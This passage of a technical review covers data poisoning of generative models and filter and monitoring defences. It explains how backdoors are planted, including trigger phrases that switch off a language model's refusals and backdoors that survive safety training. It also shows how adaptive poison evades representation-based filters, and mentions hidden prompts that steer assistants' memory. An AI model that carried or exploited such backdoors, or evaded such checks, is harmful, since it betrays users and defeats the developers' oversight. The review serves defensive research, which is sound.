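# Filtering poisoned samples and monitoring training as defences for generative models in industry

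## How poisoned data reaches a generative model, and where a defence can look

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the examples a machine-learning model learns from. Generative models, which produce images, text, sensor readings or other content resembling their training data, are highly vulnerable to it because developers usually train them on very large collections of material made by strangers. Anyone who can add altered examples to such a collection gains some influence over what the model produces.

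Two kinds of defence act before the model goes into use. A filter scores the training data and removes what looks suspect. A training monitor tracks quantities calculated during training and raises an alarm when they look abnormal. How well either can work depends on what the model does as it learns.

### What each kind of model learns to do

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, in small steps to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The main families of generative model differ in what the loss measures.

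An autoencoder has the simplest loss. One network, the encoder, compresses a sample $x$ into a short list of numbers, and another, the decoder, tries to rebuild the sample from that list. If $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt version, the loss is the average squared difference between the two, as Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, sets out:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

A plain autoencoder generates poor samples because a code picked at random often decodes to nonsense. A variational autoencoder penalises codes that stray from a standard normal distribution, so random codes drawn from that distribution decode to something plausible. Factories and network operators also use autoencoders to detect anomalies. An engineer trains one on records of normal operation and treats a large reconstruction error on a new record as a warning.

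A generative adversarial network (GAN) sets two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a sample is real. *Comparative Study on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) likens them to counterfeiters and police. The discriminator's loss, as it stands in *Learning beyond sensations* (2023), is

$$L = -\log D(x) - \log\bigl(1 - D(G(z))\bigr)$$

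The discriminator is trained to lower this number and the generator to raise it. Because an improvement in one network raises the other's loss, neither loss necessarily falls steadily, even when training goes well. This makes a GAN's training curve, the plot of loss against training steps, hard to use as evidence of tampering.

Diffusion models, which many current image generators use, learn to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, introduced the training step that is now in wide use. The program takes a clean image $x_0$, picks a step number $t$ at random (between 1 and 1,000 in their experiments), draws random noise $\epsilon$ and mixes the two:

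$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows, so the mixture ranges from a nearly clean image to nearly pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture and the step number and guesses the noise. Its loss is the squared error of the guess:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$$

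To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time. *Spatio-temporal Latent Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Reduced-order Modeling* (2026) also applies the same loss to dynamical systems, where the aim is to approximate a computationally demanding simulation with a model that needs less compute.

The program draws $t$ and $\epsilon$ afresh each time it computes this loss, so the same image gives a different loss on every visit, and one high value means little. The loss also measures output quality only loosely. Ho and colleagues obtained their formula by dropping the weights from a stricter probabilistic objective. On a standard set of small images, this improved the generated pictures, reducing their FID (a distance from real images) from 13.51 to 3.17, but made the model's statistical fit to the data slightly worse.

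A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from those before it. Its loss, the cross-entropy, is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, shows that developers use this same objective for both pre-training, the long first phase on raw internet text, and supervised fine-tuning, a shorter phase on a small set of ideal answers. Developers commonly switch to reinforcement learning only after these two phases, training the model to raise a score that a second model has learned from human preferences.

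None of these formulas has a term for whether a sample is true or where it came from. Once a model has learned a poisoned sample, that sample lowers the loss just as a clean one does. Monitoring can therefore detect poisoned samples only if they behave differently from clean ones while the model is still learning them.

### Where someone can alter the data

Attackers have the most opportunity to introduce poisoned data at the start, when developers scrape the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of text, far more than any staff could read. Some publishers of training sets distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content, so an outsider can buy domains on the list and replace what they serve. To help prevent this, the publisher can issue a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each file, for the downloader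 to check. This check detects content that someone swapped after publication, but not content that was already bad when the publisher first collected it.

Outside suppliers handle the data that a company buys or sends out for labelling. A labeller can attach wrong labels or, for an image generator, wrong captions. Often, however, the attacker controls the samples but not the labels. In malware detection, for example, anybody can submit a file to a shared service, and antivirus software then labels it. Researchers call poison that works under this restriction "clean-label". It is harder to catch by checking labels because the labels are right.

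The next stage, fine-tuning, uses smaller data sets, and the phases that use written instructions or human preferences may draw on many contributors. A company may also start from a model that somebody else trained, in which case any poisoned data used to train it never pass through the company's own filter. Experiments that Vassilev and colleagues cite found that backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only when a certain input is present) survived both a later user's fine-tuning and additional safety training.

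Retraining on data from the running plant gives attackers a route specific to industrial systems. Machines wear and processes drift, so engineers often use this data to retrain the detectors that protect industrial control systems. An attacker who can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while they collect it trains the detector to treat such signals as normal, so it later misses the real attack.

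An insider can use any of these routes, and an employee with write access to the stored data can also alter it after the filter has run. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* recommends restricting who may modify training data and recording where the data came from. These are ordinary security measures, and probably the only ones that address this case directly.

### What the attacker wants

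The crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything. Early attacks on spam filters, for example, used spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, until the filter began to block mail people wanted. This damage usually shows up in routine performance measurements.

An attacker may instead corrupt a single concept, so that a model draws or describes one subject wrongly but otherwise behaves well, and its average scores barely change. Vassilev and colleagues call such targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite a proof that no general defence exists for a variant aimed at a whole subgroup of the data.

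A backdoor is a narrower attack that takes effect only when the input contains a trigger. Gu and colleagues introduced the idea in BadNets (2017). They added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, so the classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to the attacker's chosen class. In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase that switches off the model's refusals. Tests that lack the trigger will not reveal the behaviour.

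The remaining aim is to shift a statistical relation. Suppose a model generates synthetic pump readings. Every temperature and pressure in its training data is within the usual range, but somebody has re-paired them so that pressure falls as temperature rises. The model learns this false relation, and a filter that checks one reading at a time cannot detect the change.

Ordinary bad data can cause similar harm. The web contains many mislabelled photographs and false statements that no attacker put there, and *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists noisy data among the causes of hallucination, in which a model confidently produces false information. The paper treats hallucination as mainly a reliability problem because it needs no attacker. Accidental errors tend to be scattered, while a poisoner's samples push the model in the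 same direction. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, will also design the samples to pass it. A filter that works well against accidental errors may therefore fail against deliberate ones.

Poisoning also differs from attacks on a finished model because it changes the model's parameters. An attacker can fool a cleanly trained model by adding a perturbation, a small and often invisible change, to an input image, or by hiding instructions in a web page that a chatbot will read. The chatbot works normally again once the malicious page is removed, whereas a poisoned model stays poisoned until somebody repairs or retrains it.

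### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Much of the news about "AI poisoning" fails that test. The best-documented real cases are older, and Vassilev and colleagues describe three. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay, the only generative system of the three, in 2016 after Twitter users poisoned it in less than 24 hours of conversation. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Others submitted variants of a ransomware family to the VirusTotal scanning service so that it would misclassify the family. All three systems kept learning from new input after release, so the attackers did not need to reach a training set in advance.

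Public campaigns against scraping have since multiplied. Poison Fountain, which drew press attention in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead AI companies' crawlers to a nearly endless supply of code with logic errors. Futurism noted that nobody yet knew how many sites would adopt it or how easily the companies could filter the material out. SoylentNews' *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form of civil disobedience?* lists tools for people protecting their own work: Glaze and Nightshade for artists, CoProtector for code repositories, and Silverer, from Monash University and the Australian Federal Police, for personal photographs. Other site owners run "tarpits" such as Nepenthes, which trap crawlers in endless pages of generated junk, mainly to waste their time.

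It is unclear whether any of this has changed a commercial model. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?* ("How does AI poisoning work?"), a Russian summary of a MakeUseOf article, concludes that nobody can prove that poisoning is widely effective, partly because AI companies clean their data and seldom comment.

Most of the striking successes have come through content that AI systems read after training, from web search or stored memory. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a Reddit group with 46,000 followers once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to repeat a false report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on his own website, ranked himself first, and found leading chatbots repeating it in less than 24 hours. Despite the title, that speed suggests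 the chatbots used live web search, because developers do not normally retrain and release a large model overnight. ITPro reports that Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct hidden prompts from 31 companies in 60 days of email traffic. These were instructions for AI assistants to favour a brand, and they targeted the assistant's stored memory rather than its training.

Coverage of these recent campaigns documents no deployed generative model that learned something false or harmful from them. This is weak reassurance, because developers rarely publish what their filters catch, and a working backdoor would have no visible effect until someone used it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that hospitals and banks are more attractive targets, because their systems often learn from narrower data with fewer checks. The argument is plausible, but the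 article gives no examples.

### Where a defence can look

Li and colleagues sort the defences by when they act. Before training, a filter examines the samples. An early design added each sample to the training set and rejected it if the model's accuracy fell. This is far too slow for a large generative model because it requires retraining the model for every sample. Later filters look for outliers or compare the samples with reference data that the defender knows to be clean.

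During training, the defender can watch the loss and its gradient, the direction in which a sample pushes the parameters. Some methods also leave the samples with the highest loss out of the calculation. After training, the defender can audit the model by trying to reconstruct a hidden trigger, inspecting the network's internal activity for signs of a backdoor, or tracing a known failure back to the samples that caused it. By then the developer has paid for the training run, and many audit methods assume that the trigger always looks the same.

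All of these methods assume something about what poison looks like. Vassilev and colleagues report a finding by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without some assumption about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data.

Three numbers describe how well a filter does. Let TP be the poisoned samples it flags, FN the poisoned samples it misses, FP the clean samples it wrongly flags and TN the clean samples it passes. Then

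$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

A filter's precision depends on how much of the data is poisoned, so a published precision means little without the share of poison in the test. If 100 of 100,000 images are poisoned, a filter might flag 90 of them along with 999 of the 99,900 clean images. Its recall is then 90% and its false positive rate 1%, but its precision is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%, so about eleven of every twelve images it removes are clean. If 10,000 of the 100,000 images were poisoned instead, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 91%.

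Recall can also make a filter look more effective than it is. At 90% recall, ten poisoned images get through in the first example and a thousand in the second. The number that get through may matter more than the percentage caught, because in a joint study by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in language models of several sizes.

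## Outlier filters: finding poison in a model's internal representations

To filter a data set, a defender needs a score that is higher for poisoned samples than for clean ones. Raw data rarely provide one, because altering a few pixels changes an image far less than one clean photograph differs from another. In 2018, two research groups instead built filters that use a network's representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each sample before producing an output. Both filters were designed to protect classifiers, networks that assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. Researchers still use both filters as baselines for newer ones.

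### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) studied backdoors like those in BadNets. In one example, the attacker adds a coloured pixel to pictures of planes and labels them "bird". The images labelled "bird" then include both real birds and marked planes. Because the mark alone is enough to predict the label, the network learns to represent it strongly. This separates the two groups in the network's internal representations, even though their pixel values overlap.

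The filter works as follows:

1. Train the network on the whole data set, poison included.
2. Take all the samples with one label and record their representations $r_1, \dots, r_n$ from one of the network's later layers.
3. Subtract the average representation $\bar{r}$ from each, which centres them on zero.
4. Find the direction $v$ along which the centred representations vary most.
5. Score each sample by its squared distance from the centre along that direction, $\tau_i = \bigl((r_i - \bar{r}) \cdot v\bigr)^2$.
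6. Remove the samples with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the defender expects to be poisoned. Repeat for every label, then train again from scratch.

Suppose six images carry the label "bird" and the network represents each with only two numbers. F is the poisoned one.

| Image | First number | Second number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |
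| D | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| F (poisoned) | 8 | 5 | 25 |

The average is (3, 5). The squared deviations from it sum to 32 for the first number and 18 for the second, and the two numbers are uncorrelated, so $v$ points along the first. Each score is therefore the squared difference between the first number and 3. If the defender expects one poisoned image, the filter removes 1.5 images, rounded up to two, so it discards F and, wrongly, A.

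If F is closer, at (5, 5), the squared deviations of the first number add up to only 9.5, so the direction of greatest variance switches to the second number. F's second number is exactly average, so F scores 0, and the filter discards B and C, which are both clean.

Tran and colleagues proved how large a gap is enough. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of poison among the samples with a given label, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the average representations of the clean and poisoned samples, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If

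$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

then some cut-off along $v$ catches all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poison, and wrongly catches at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean data. With 5% poison the gap must be about 11 times $\sigma$, and with 0.5% about 35 times. The filter can succeed without this guarantee, as it did with F in its first position, but rarer poison generally has to lie further out.

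Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They poisoned one class at a time, adding poisoned images equal to 5% or 10% of the class's original size. The filter removed every poisoned image in nine of the sixteen configurations in their main results. After retraining, the trigger fooled the network at most about one percentage point more often than it did a network trained on clean data. In the worst case, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, too few to keep the backdoor working. The original backdoor had also been weakest in that case, fooling the network 74% of the time. The same procedure failed when applied directly to pixels.

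The group also tested the filter on more varied clean data. They merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and poisoned it with marked cars. The filter still removed every poisoned image.

### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) started from the similar observation that a poisoned network may label both a real speed-limit sign and a doctored stop sign "speed limit", but for different reasons. The first image has the features of a speed-limit sign, while the second has the features of a stop sign plus the trigger. The activations, which are the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, should therefore differ between the two images.

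Their method trains the network on the untrusted data, records these activations and groups them by label. It then compresses each list of activations to ten numbers and runs k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters, here two, so that each point lies near its cluster's centre. In the toy example, with F at (8, 5), k-means puts F in one cluster and the five clean images in the other. But it always returns two clusters, so without F it would split the clean images, putting B or C on its own.

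The defender therefore needs a second test to decide whether either cluster is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three:

- **Reclassification.** Train a new network without the suspect cluster and let it label the removed samples. If it calls most of the "speed limit" images stop signs, they are probably poison. This was the most reliable test, but it costs another training run.
- **Relative size.** A poisoned class usually splits into a small cluster and a large one, in proportion to the poison. Clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30.
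- **Silhouette score.** This number measures how well two clusters fit the data. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned classes at least 0.15, but one poisoned class scored only 0.09.

On handwritten digits with 10% poison, clustering the model's internal representations separated poisoned from clean data with an F1 score of 99.96%, compared with 15.8% for clustering the raw pixels. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are.) The method made no errors on traffic signs or on film reviews, where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of the text. The poison shares were high, between 10% and 33% of the affected class. On traffic signs, poisoning 10% or less of the class did not produce a working backdoor.

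### When poison does not stand out

Both filters assume that poisoned and clean samples separate in representation space, a property called latent separability. It held for the attacks the two groups tried, but these were quite simple and used wrong labels and the same visible mark on many images.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on less obvious poison, using 800 images of which 100 were poisoned. The filter could flag up to 135 images and was given the class to search. It found no poison for most of the class pairs tested, and almost half the poisoned images in the best case. Small visible triggers may also be hard to detect. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that a related clustering method could not separate the classes of sample well when the trigger on CIFAR-10 was a single pixel. Tran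 and colleagues had removed most single-pixel poison from the same data set, so the outcome seems to depend on the details of the attack and the filter.

None of this required an adaptive attacker, one who designs the poison to pass the filter. Such attackers are a realistic worry because the methods are public. IBM's open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, for example, includes activation clustering, so an attacker can privately test poison against it. Chen and colleagues considered adaptive attacks and saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense", though they called for further work.

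In the same month, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reported attacks that passed five simpler filters. These filters mostly examined the input features directly. They scored samples by their distance from the class average, that distance measured only along the line between the two class averages, their loss, their distance from their nearest neighbours, or how poorly the main directions of variation described them. The attacker could add poison equal to at most 3% of the clean data, and each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class, which was more samples than the attacker had added.

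Even so, the error of a spam classifier rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. In another test, the error of a classifier of dog and fish photographs rose from about 1% to 8%, but the same attack barely affected a classifier of handwritten ones and sevens. Older attacks, which were not designed with the filters in mind, failed against them. This contrast is probably the paper's most useful result, because it means that a filter's success against ordinary poison is weak evidence of how it will do against an adaptive attacker.

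The numbers are limited evidence because Koh and colleagues attacked linear classifiers, which are much simpler than neural networks, and aimed to raise the overall error rather than plant a backdoor. They also gave the attacker the clean training data and the test set, on the grounds that a defence should hold even against a well-informed opponent.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested the representation filters against an attacker who controlled only some of the data and did not control the training process. In the main experiment, 150 CIFAR-10 images carried the attack. The filters tested included SCAn and SPECTRE, two later methods that also assume latent separability.

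| Filter | Poison removed, six ordinary attacks | Poison removed, two adaptive attacks | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 10–13% | 4.2–4.5% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0–7.1% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0–4.9% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 0–7% | 0.2–0.5% |

After filtering and retraining, the trigger for one adaptive attack still worked at least 62% of the time, and the trigger for the other at least 93%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed near 91.5%, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem. The older filters were also inconsistent against ordinary attacks. Activation clustering removed every poisoned image in one case and none in two others. Spectral signatures always discards a quota of images, so it removed 15% of them when Qi and colleagues ran it on unpoisoned data.

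The adaptive attacks became much easier to detect as the number of poisoned images grew towards 1,000. Some difference between the representations of poisoned and clean images also remained, visible to someone who already knew which images were poisoned. It is an open question whether a practical filter could find that difference without this knowledge. But SPECTRE went from detecting almost all the poisoned images to almost none, which suggests that its earlier results depended on attackers who were not trying to avoid it.

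### The argument that no filter can work without assumptions

A defender might hope that a cleverer filter would need no such assumption. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that this is impossible. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A feature is any property that an input either has or lacks, such as cat ears. A trigger meets this definition, because an image either contains it or does not.
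2. A trigger can be an ordinary object. The group pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels alone. The resulting classifier leaned towards "cat" whenever somebody added a hat to another picture.
3. The same relation can arise without an attacker. A classifier trained on the unaltered ImageNet leans towards "tennis ball" when somebody adds a tennis ball to a picture of something else. Deer antlers have a similar effect on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10.
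4. A filter that has only the data to go on must treat identical data identically. If a planted relation and a natural one look the same in the data, it cannot flag one and pass the other.
5. Any filter that does tell them apart must therefore assume something about what clean data, or attacks, look like.

The third premise has some independent support. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a search for natural backdoors in networks that nobody had attacked. Activation clustering could not distinguish image sets containing these backdoors from clean sets, and it scored many of the clean sets as more suspicious.

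Removing every feature that has too much influence on the model, whoever planted it, would also remove some useful ones. A network that ignores antlers will be worse at recognising deer. The argument rules out a universal filter, but a filter might still work if its assumption is true of the particular data and attacker. A defender could also use evidence from outside the data, such as a record of who supplied each sample.

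Khaddaj and colleagues therefore ask which assumptions make detection possible again, and how each might fail:

| Assumption | What would break it |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples have separate representations | An adaptive attack that mixes them |
| The trigger is small or has a simple form | A natural object such as a hat |
| Poisoned samples do not help the model classify clean ones | Some attacks that use correct labels |
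| Common features are enough to classify clean data well | Rare examples that matter for accuracy |
| The trigger is the strongest feature in the data | A natural feature with more influence |

The last assumption is their own proposal. They define the strength of a feature by how much one more example of it changes the model. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output, a measure of how confidently it gives the assigned label, on examples with the feature when the training set contains exactly $k$ others like them. The strength is then

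$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A working backdoor should be strong in this sense, because training on the poison takes the model from doing poorly on triggered images to doing well on them. If a natural feature were stronger, an attacker would have done better to use it instead.

Khaddaj and colleagues tried the resulting filter in eight tests on CIFAR-10. After they removed the top-scoring images and retrained, accuracy on triggered images was between 83% and 85% in every test. In one test, it was 11% without a defence, 11% after activation clustering and 13% after spectral signatures. Spectral signatures did as well as the new filter in two other tests, both with correctly labelled poison. The new filter lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about one to three percentage points.

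Even this assumption failed once, when 5% of the whole data set was poisoned. Half of the data already contained so many poisoned examples that adding more made no difference, and the measured strength fell to nearly zero. The group fixed this by training on smaller subsets. But in each test, they estimated the strengths by training 100,000 small networks on random subsets of the data, which nobody could do with a large generative model.

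### What changes when the model generates

Both of the 2018 filters rely on class labels, which a generative model's training data usually lacks. They compare each sample labelled "bird", for example, with the other samples labelled "bird". Without labels, a filter has to compare each sample with the whole data set, which weakens the filter in two ways.

The first is dilution. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned images made up 5% of one class but only about 0.5% of the full data set. By the inequality above, this tenfold drop in $\varepsilon$ makes the required squared gap ten times larger. $\sigma^2$ also grows, because birds, lorries and frogs together vary more than birds alone. The "pets" test showed that the filter can work on two merged classes, but a web-scale collection may contain thousands of subjects with no clear borders between them.

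Labels also help separate poisoned samples during training, because a classifier amplifies a trigger that predicts the label. An image generator has no label to predict, so its representations may be much less likely to separate poisoned samples from clean ones. Chen and colleagues' reclassification test also doesn't apply, because a suspect sample has no true class to return to.

Both filters also add to the cost of training, because they require training a network on the poisoned data, removing the suspicious samples and training again. This is a minor expense for a small image classifier, but it could double the cost of training a large language model. A developer could take the representations from a smaller, separate model, but the trigger might not stand out in the same way.

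Li and colleagues point out that when a model combines text with images or sound, a defender cannot assume which kind of input carries the attack. An image and a caption may each look benign and cause harm only when combined, so a filter that scores them separately could pass both.

### Attempts to adapt the filters

The most direct trial on an image generator gave poor results. *VAGUEGAN* (2025) presents a poisoning attack on GANs and then tests spectral signatures against it. It took representations from the layer just before the discriminator's output and centred them all together, without class labels. Precision was 0.300 and recall 0.105, so seven in ten flagged samples were clean and about nine in ten poisoned samples went undetected. Researchers presenting an attack have an incentive to choose poison that the filter misses, so this is one bad case rather than an average. Still, poor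 performance is roughly what one would expect without class labels.

Research on code models shows how much the labels matter. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) keeps the original label-by-label procedure because its code models still have labels. Its attacks succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned, which suggests how sensitive a useful filter would have to be. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) covers the harder case of models that write code from a description in ordinary language. It adapts spectral signatures and activation clustering from work on code classifiers, and warns that methods proven on images are harder to apply to source code.

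*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) groups fine-tuning examples by the words in their responses instead of by a model's internal representations, giving more weight to rare words. An attacker who wants a specific malicious output has to include it in many examples, so the poisoned responses cluster together while the clean ones scatter. The method therefore treats samples that resemble each other too closely as suspicious, which is almost the reverse of looking for outliers. Clustering a large data set this way takes a lot of memory, so the method first discards many of the clean samples. It also depends on the attacker wanting much the same response each time. A backdoor that made a model subtly worse at many different tasks might not produce a cluster of similar responses.

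*GradSentry* (2026) measures how evenly each sample's gradient spreads over different directions, without comparing samples with one another. In its experiments, the gradients of poisoned samples were spread more evenly than those of clean ones, across several data sets, attacks and shares of poison. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, and the paper leaves open whether the method would work in pre-training.

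The best recent figures come from *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026), which examines the fine-tuned language model instead of filtering its data. It measures how the model's internal activations shift on a set of unlabelled prompts, and uses a second network to separate changes of meaning from changes of style. With 1% of the fine-tuning examples poisoned, it reached an AUROC of 1.000, meaning that contaminated models always scored higher than clean ones. Harmful text appeared in the models' output only once the share of poison exceeded 7.5%. Parekh reports the same success with four model architectures, no false alarms on harmless fine-tuning, and resistance to two kinds of adaptive attack. These are the author's own tests, however, and SPECTRE also had near-perfect results until another group designed poison to defeat it.

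## A diffusion model trained on adversarially perturbed images

The filters in the previous section look for a minority of samples that differ from the rest. Poison can also be faint changes to a large share of the images in every class. In *Deceptive Diffusion*, Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024) studied this case using adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. They asked whether a diffusion model trained on such images would generate new ones that also fool the classifier.

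### The experiment

The group used MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. They trained a small classifier, which labelled 99.02% of the test images correctly. They also trained a diffusion model on the clean digits and their labels, so that it could generate a digit on request. The classifier labelled 99.5% of this model's images as the requested digit.

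They then attacked the classifier with projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, and scales the total change back whenever it exceeds a fixed limit. They set the limit to a Euclidean length of 2, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over 784 pixels, that is about 7% of the brightness range per pixel. They counted any wrong class as a success. The attack succeeded on 86.5% of the training images, producing 51,918 perturbed digits.

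The group then trained a new diffusion model on the perturbed digits, with their correct labels. The model generated 100 images of each digit, and the classifier misread 93.6% of them, including every nine. The mistakes resembled those the original attack had caused. For each digit, the two patterns of answers had a correlation of 0.79 to 0.98, although the diffusion model had never received the wrong classes. It had apparently learned the perturbation as part of how each digit looks.

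The group also trained models on mixtures of clean and perturbed images:

| Share of training images perturbed | Generated images misclassified |
|---|---|
| 20% | 16.8% |
| 40% | 35.4% |
| 60% | 53.8% |
| 80% | 72.8% |
| 100% | 93.6% |

The damage is roughly proportional to the share of perturbed training images, whereas a few hundred documents can be enough to install a backdoor. If this also holds for smaller shares, an attacker who perturbs 1% of the images would spoil about 1% of the output. That would be hard to notice, because the classifier already misread 0.5% of the clean model's images.

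Beerens and colleagues used the same classifier to guide the attack and to evaluate the results, so the experiment does not show that the generated images would fool a different one. They leave that test and "finding computable signatures" of the threat to future work. They did not test any defences.

### Why this matters for synthetic training data

A manufacturer with thousands of photographs of sound parts but few of cracked ones could train a diffusion model on the cracked parts and use its output to train an inspection classifier. A hospital might do the same for a rare disease. If an attacker has perturbed the training images, the diffusion model can produce any number of new images with the same perturbation. Engineers can't compare these images with clean originals because none exist.

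The harm depends on how the company uses the images. If it lets an existing classifier label them, that classifier may mark cracked parts as sound, and the next classifier will learn the error. If the company keeps the correct labels, the effect is less certain. Training on correctly labelled adversarial examples is a common way to make classifiers more robust, and Beerens and colleagues suggest using their images for this. However, the published version of their paper also cites earlier work showing that adversarial examples can be effective poison. They did not train a classifier on their generated images, so their experiment does not show which effect would be stronger.

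### Detectors of adversarial examples

An obvious defence is to run a detector of adversarial examples over the training set. Researchers designed these detectors to protect trained classifiers, and the detectors have a poor record. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten they tested.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than expected even when the attacker did not know about them. One had caught 99% of the perturbed images made with simple attacks, but against a stronger attack it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of the clean images.

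Carlini and Wagner then let the attacker take the detector into account. Against one detector, for example, the attacker starts from a clean image $x$ and searches for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x' - x\|^2 + c\,\bigl(\ell(x') + \ell_2(x')\bigr)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The term $\ell$ falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong answer, $\ell_2$ falls as the image looks more normal to the detector, and $c$ sets the balance. Five of the detectors gave no extra protection against attacks of this kind. The best detector measured how much the classifier's answer varied when parts of the network were switched off at random. On CIFAR-10, it forced the attacker to make changes about five times larger, but people still could not see them.

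Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a theoretical reason for doubting strong claims about detectors. Suppose a detector labels a clean image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. One can then build a classifier that withstands any perturbation up to $\epsilon/2$:

1. Give the perturbed image to the detector. If the detector accepts it, use the label.
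2. If not, search within $\epsilon/2$ of the perturbed image for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the clean original is in range.
3. Use the label of the image found. It must be correct, because that image is at most $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ from the original.

The search is far too slow for practical use, but it allows a comparison between detectors and known classifiers. One published detector had a claimed accuracy of 75% against perturbations of size 2.9 on CIFAR-10. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Twelve of the fourteen detectors that Tramèr examined implied a similar breakthrough. He thought it more likely that they had been tested against weak attacks. The theorem suggests that a detector can't do much better than a robust classifier, though it does not rule out detection.

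Recent detectors score well against standard attacks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.972 on CIFAR-10 for two strong attacks, and 0.880 and 0.888 for two others. (AUROC is the chance that a perturbed image scores higher than a clean one.) The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) was trained on one attack and still performed well on four others. Neither result shows how the detector would perform against an adaptive attacker. *GraphRectify* (2026) and *Learning to Verify* (2026) both call for testing against one.

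A poisoner's perturbation must evade the detector and also remain effective after the diffusion model is trained. None of these papers tested whether one perturbation can do both.

The owner of a labelled training set also already knows the correct labels, an advantage that Tramèr's theorem leaves out. Beerens and colleagues' attack kept only images whose predicted class had changed, and left their labels the same. Flagging every image where their classifier disagreed with the label would therefore have caught nearly all the poisoned images and, judging by the classifier's test accuracy, about 1% of the clean ones.

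A company could discard the images that a classifier gets wrong, but this check was not tried and would work less well in other settings. The company would need a classifier that was trained on clean data and is fooled by the same perturbation. On a harder task, where the classifier is right only 85% of the time, the check would also discard about 15% of the clean images. Many of these would probably be the rare, difficult cases that the company wanted more of.

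### Purification

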